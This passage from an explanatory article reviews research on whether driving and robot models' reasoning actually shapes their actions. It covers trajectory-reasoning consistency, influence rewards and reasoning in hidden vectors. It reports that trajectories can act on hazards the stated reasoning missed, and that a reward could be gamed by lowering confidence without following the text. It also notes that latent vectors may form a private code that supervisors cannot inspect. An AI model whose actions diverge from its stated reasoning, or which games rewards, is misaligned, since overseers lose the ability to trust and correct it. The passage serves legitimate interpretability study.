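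The hazard test supports the same conclusion. The critic-trained model's trajectory responded properly in 21 scenes, but its reasoning did so in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the trajectory responded to a hazard that the reasoning had not properly identified. A vague mention of the hazard might have been enough to trigger the response, but it is more likely that the image still affected the trajectory directly.

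There is also evidence that rewards can change more than the text. The edits by Manalu and colleagues moved Alpamayo-1.5's path more consistently than Alpamayo-R1's, possibly because of an agreement reward, though the two models may differ in other ways. In the critic's results, the trajectory error rose from 4.17 to 4.32 m, so the reward evidently changed the paths as well as the text, though it did not necessarily make the paths follow the text.

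#### Rewarding influence directly

Foutter and colleagues also tried two rewards that come closer to dependence. The first rewards a trace for making the model's own trajectory more probable than it would be without the trace. The second compares the model's own trace with five traces that call for other manoeuvres:

reward = tanh(10 × [P(trajectory | own trace) − average P(trajectory | swapped traces)])

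The reward is zero if the model is just as likely to choose its trajectory when given a trace for a different manoeuvre. Neither reward made the outputs much more consistent. All five links held in 25.0% of outputs with the first reward, fewer than before reinforcement learning, and in 43.9% with the second, almost the same as with the ordinary trajectory reward (43.4%).

These results are weaker evidence against such rewards than they seem. A model can depend heavily on its text and still describe the road wrongly, so consistency is a poor measure of whether a reward for influence worked. The first reward also levels off very early. It passes 99% of its maximum once the trace makes the whole trajectory about 35% more probable, so using the trace more adds little reward.

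Another weakness of the swap reward is that the model could earn it without following the manoeuvre in the text. A trace from another scene may mention objects that are not in the image, and the model could learn to become less confident whenever text and image do not fit. A direct test would rewrite the manoeuvre in each trained model's trace, as Manalu and colleagues did with existing models, and measure whether the path follows the new manoeuvre more closely after one kind of training than another.

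### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some developers doubt that robots should reason in text at all. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that a sentence such as "first complete subtask 1, then subtask 2" covers many movements and gives little guidance on the one needed now. Words are also poorly suited to describing exact positions and forces. Their model instead reasons in up to two "thoughts", which are lists of numbers inside the network that it never turns into text. It then uses them to plan 16 motions in four groups of four.

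The vectors could become a private code, useful only to the network that produced them. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues keep a second copy of the model, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the original's. During training, the second copy has to predict the correct motions from the original's vectors. They also removed connections that would have let the planner for each group of motions bypass the vectors.

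In their equations, both copies still receive the observation and the instruction when they predict motions, so the second copy could succeed without using the vectors much.

Average success on LIBERO-PRO rose from 58.0% with π0.5, the robot model it builds on, to 64.0% with the new model. The gains came mainly when objects had moved (from 26.8% to 39.3%) or the task had changed (from 24.8% to 37.1%), the conditions in which repeating a memorised motion is least likely to work. On two real robots, the average share of sub-tasks completed rose by 40.4% and 26.3%. When Wu and colleagues trained the model without the explicit vectors, success fell in both of those LIBERO-PRO conditions. This suggests that the vectors help the model succeed, but it does not show how far the actions depend on them.

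A reader learns much less from these vectors than from a trace. Wu and colleagues plot them in a few dimensions and compare runs. In one test, a robot had to pick up green socks, and partway through someone threw them from its left to its right. The plotted path at first resembled runs with the socks on the left, then moved towards runs with them on the right. In another test, the path stayed in one region while people threw irrelevant objects into view, and moved away when the socks appeared.

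Such a plot can suggest that the robot has registered a change, but only to someone who has comparable runs with known outcomes. A newcomer could not tell from it which object the robot has identified or why the robot is reaching for it. Probes might recover some of that information, but if the robot mistakes a mug for a bowl, there is no written description in which a supervisor could find and correct the mistake.
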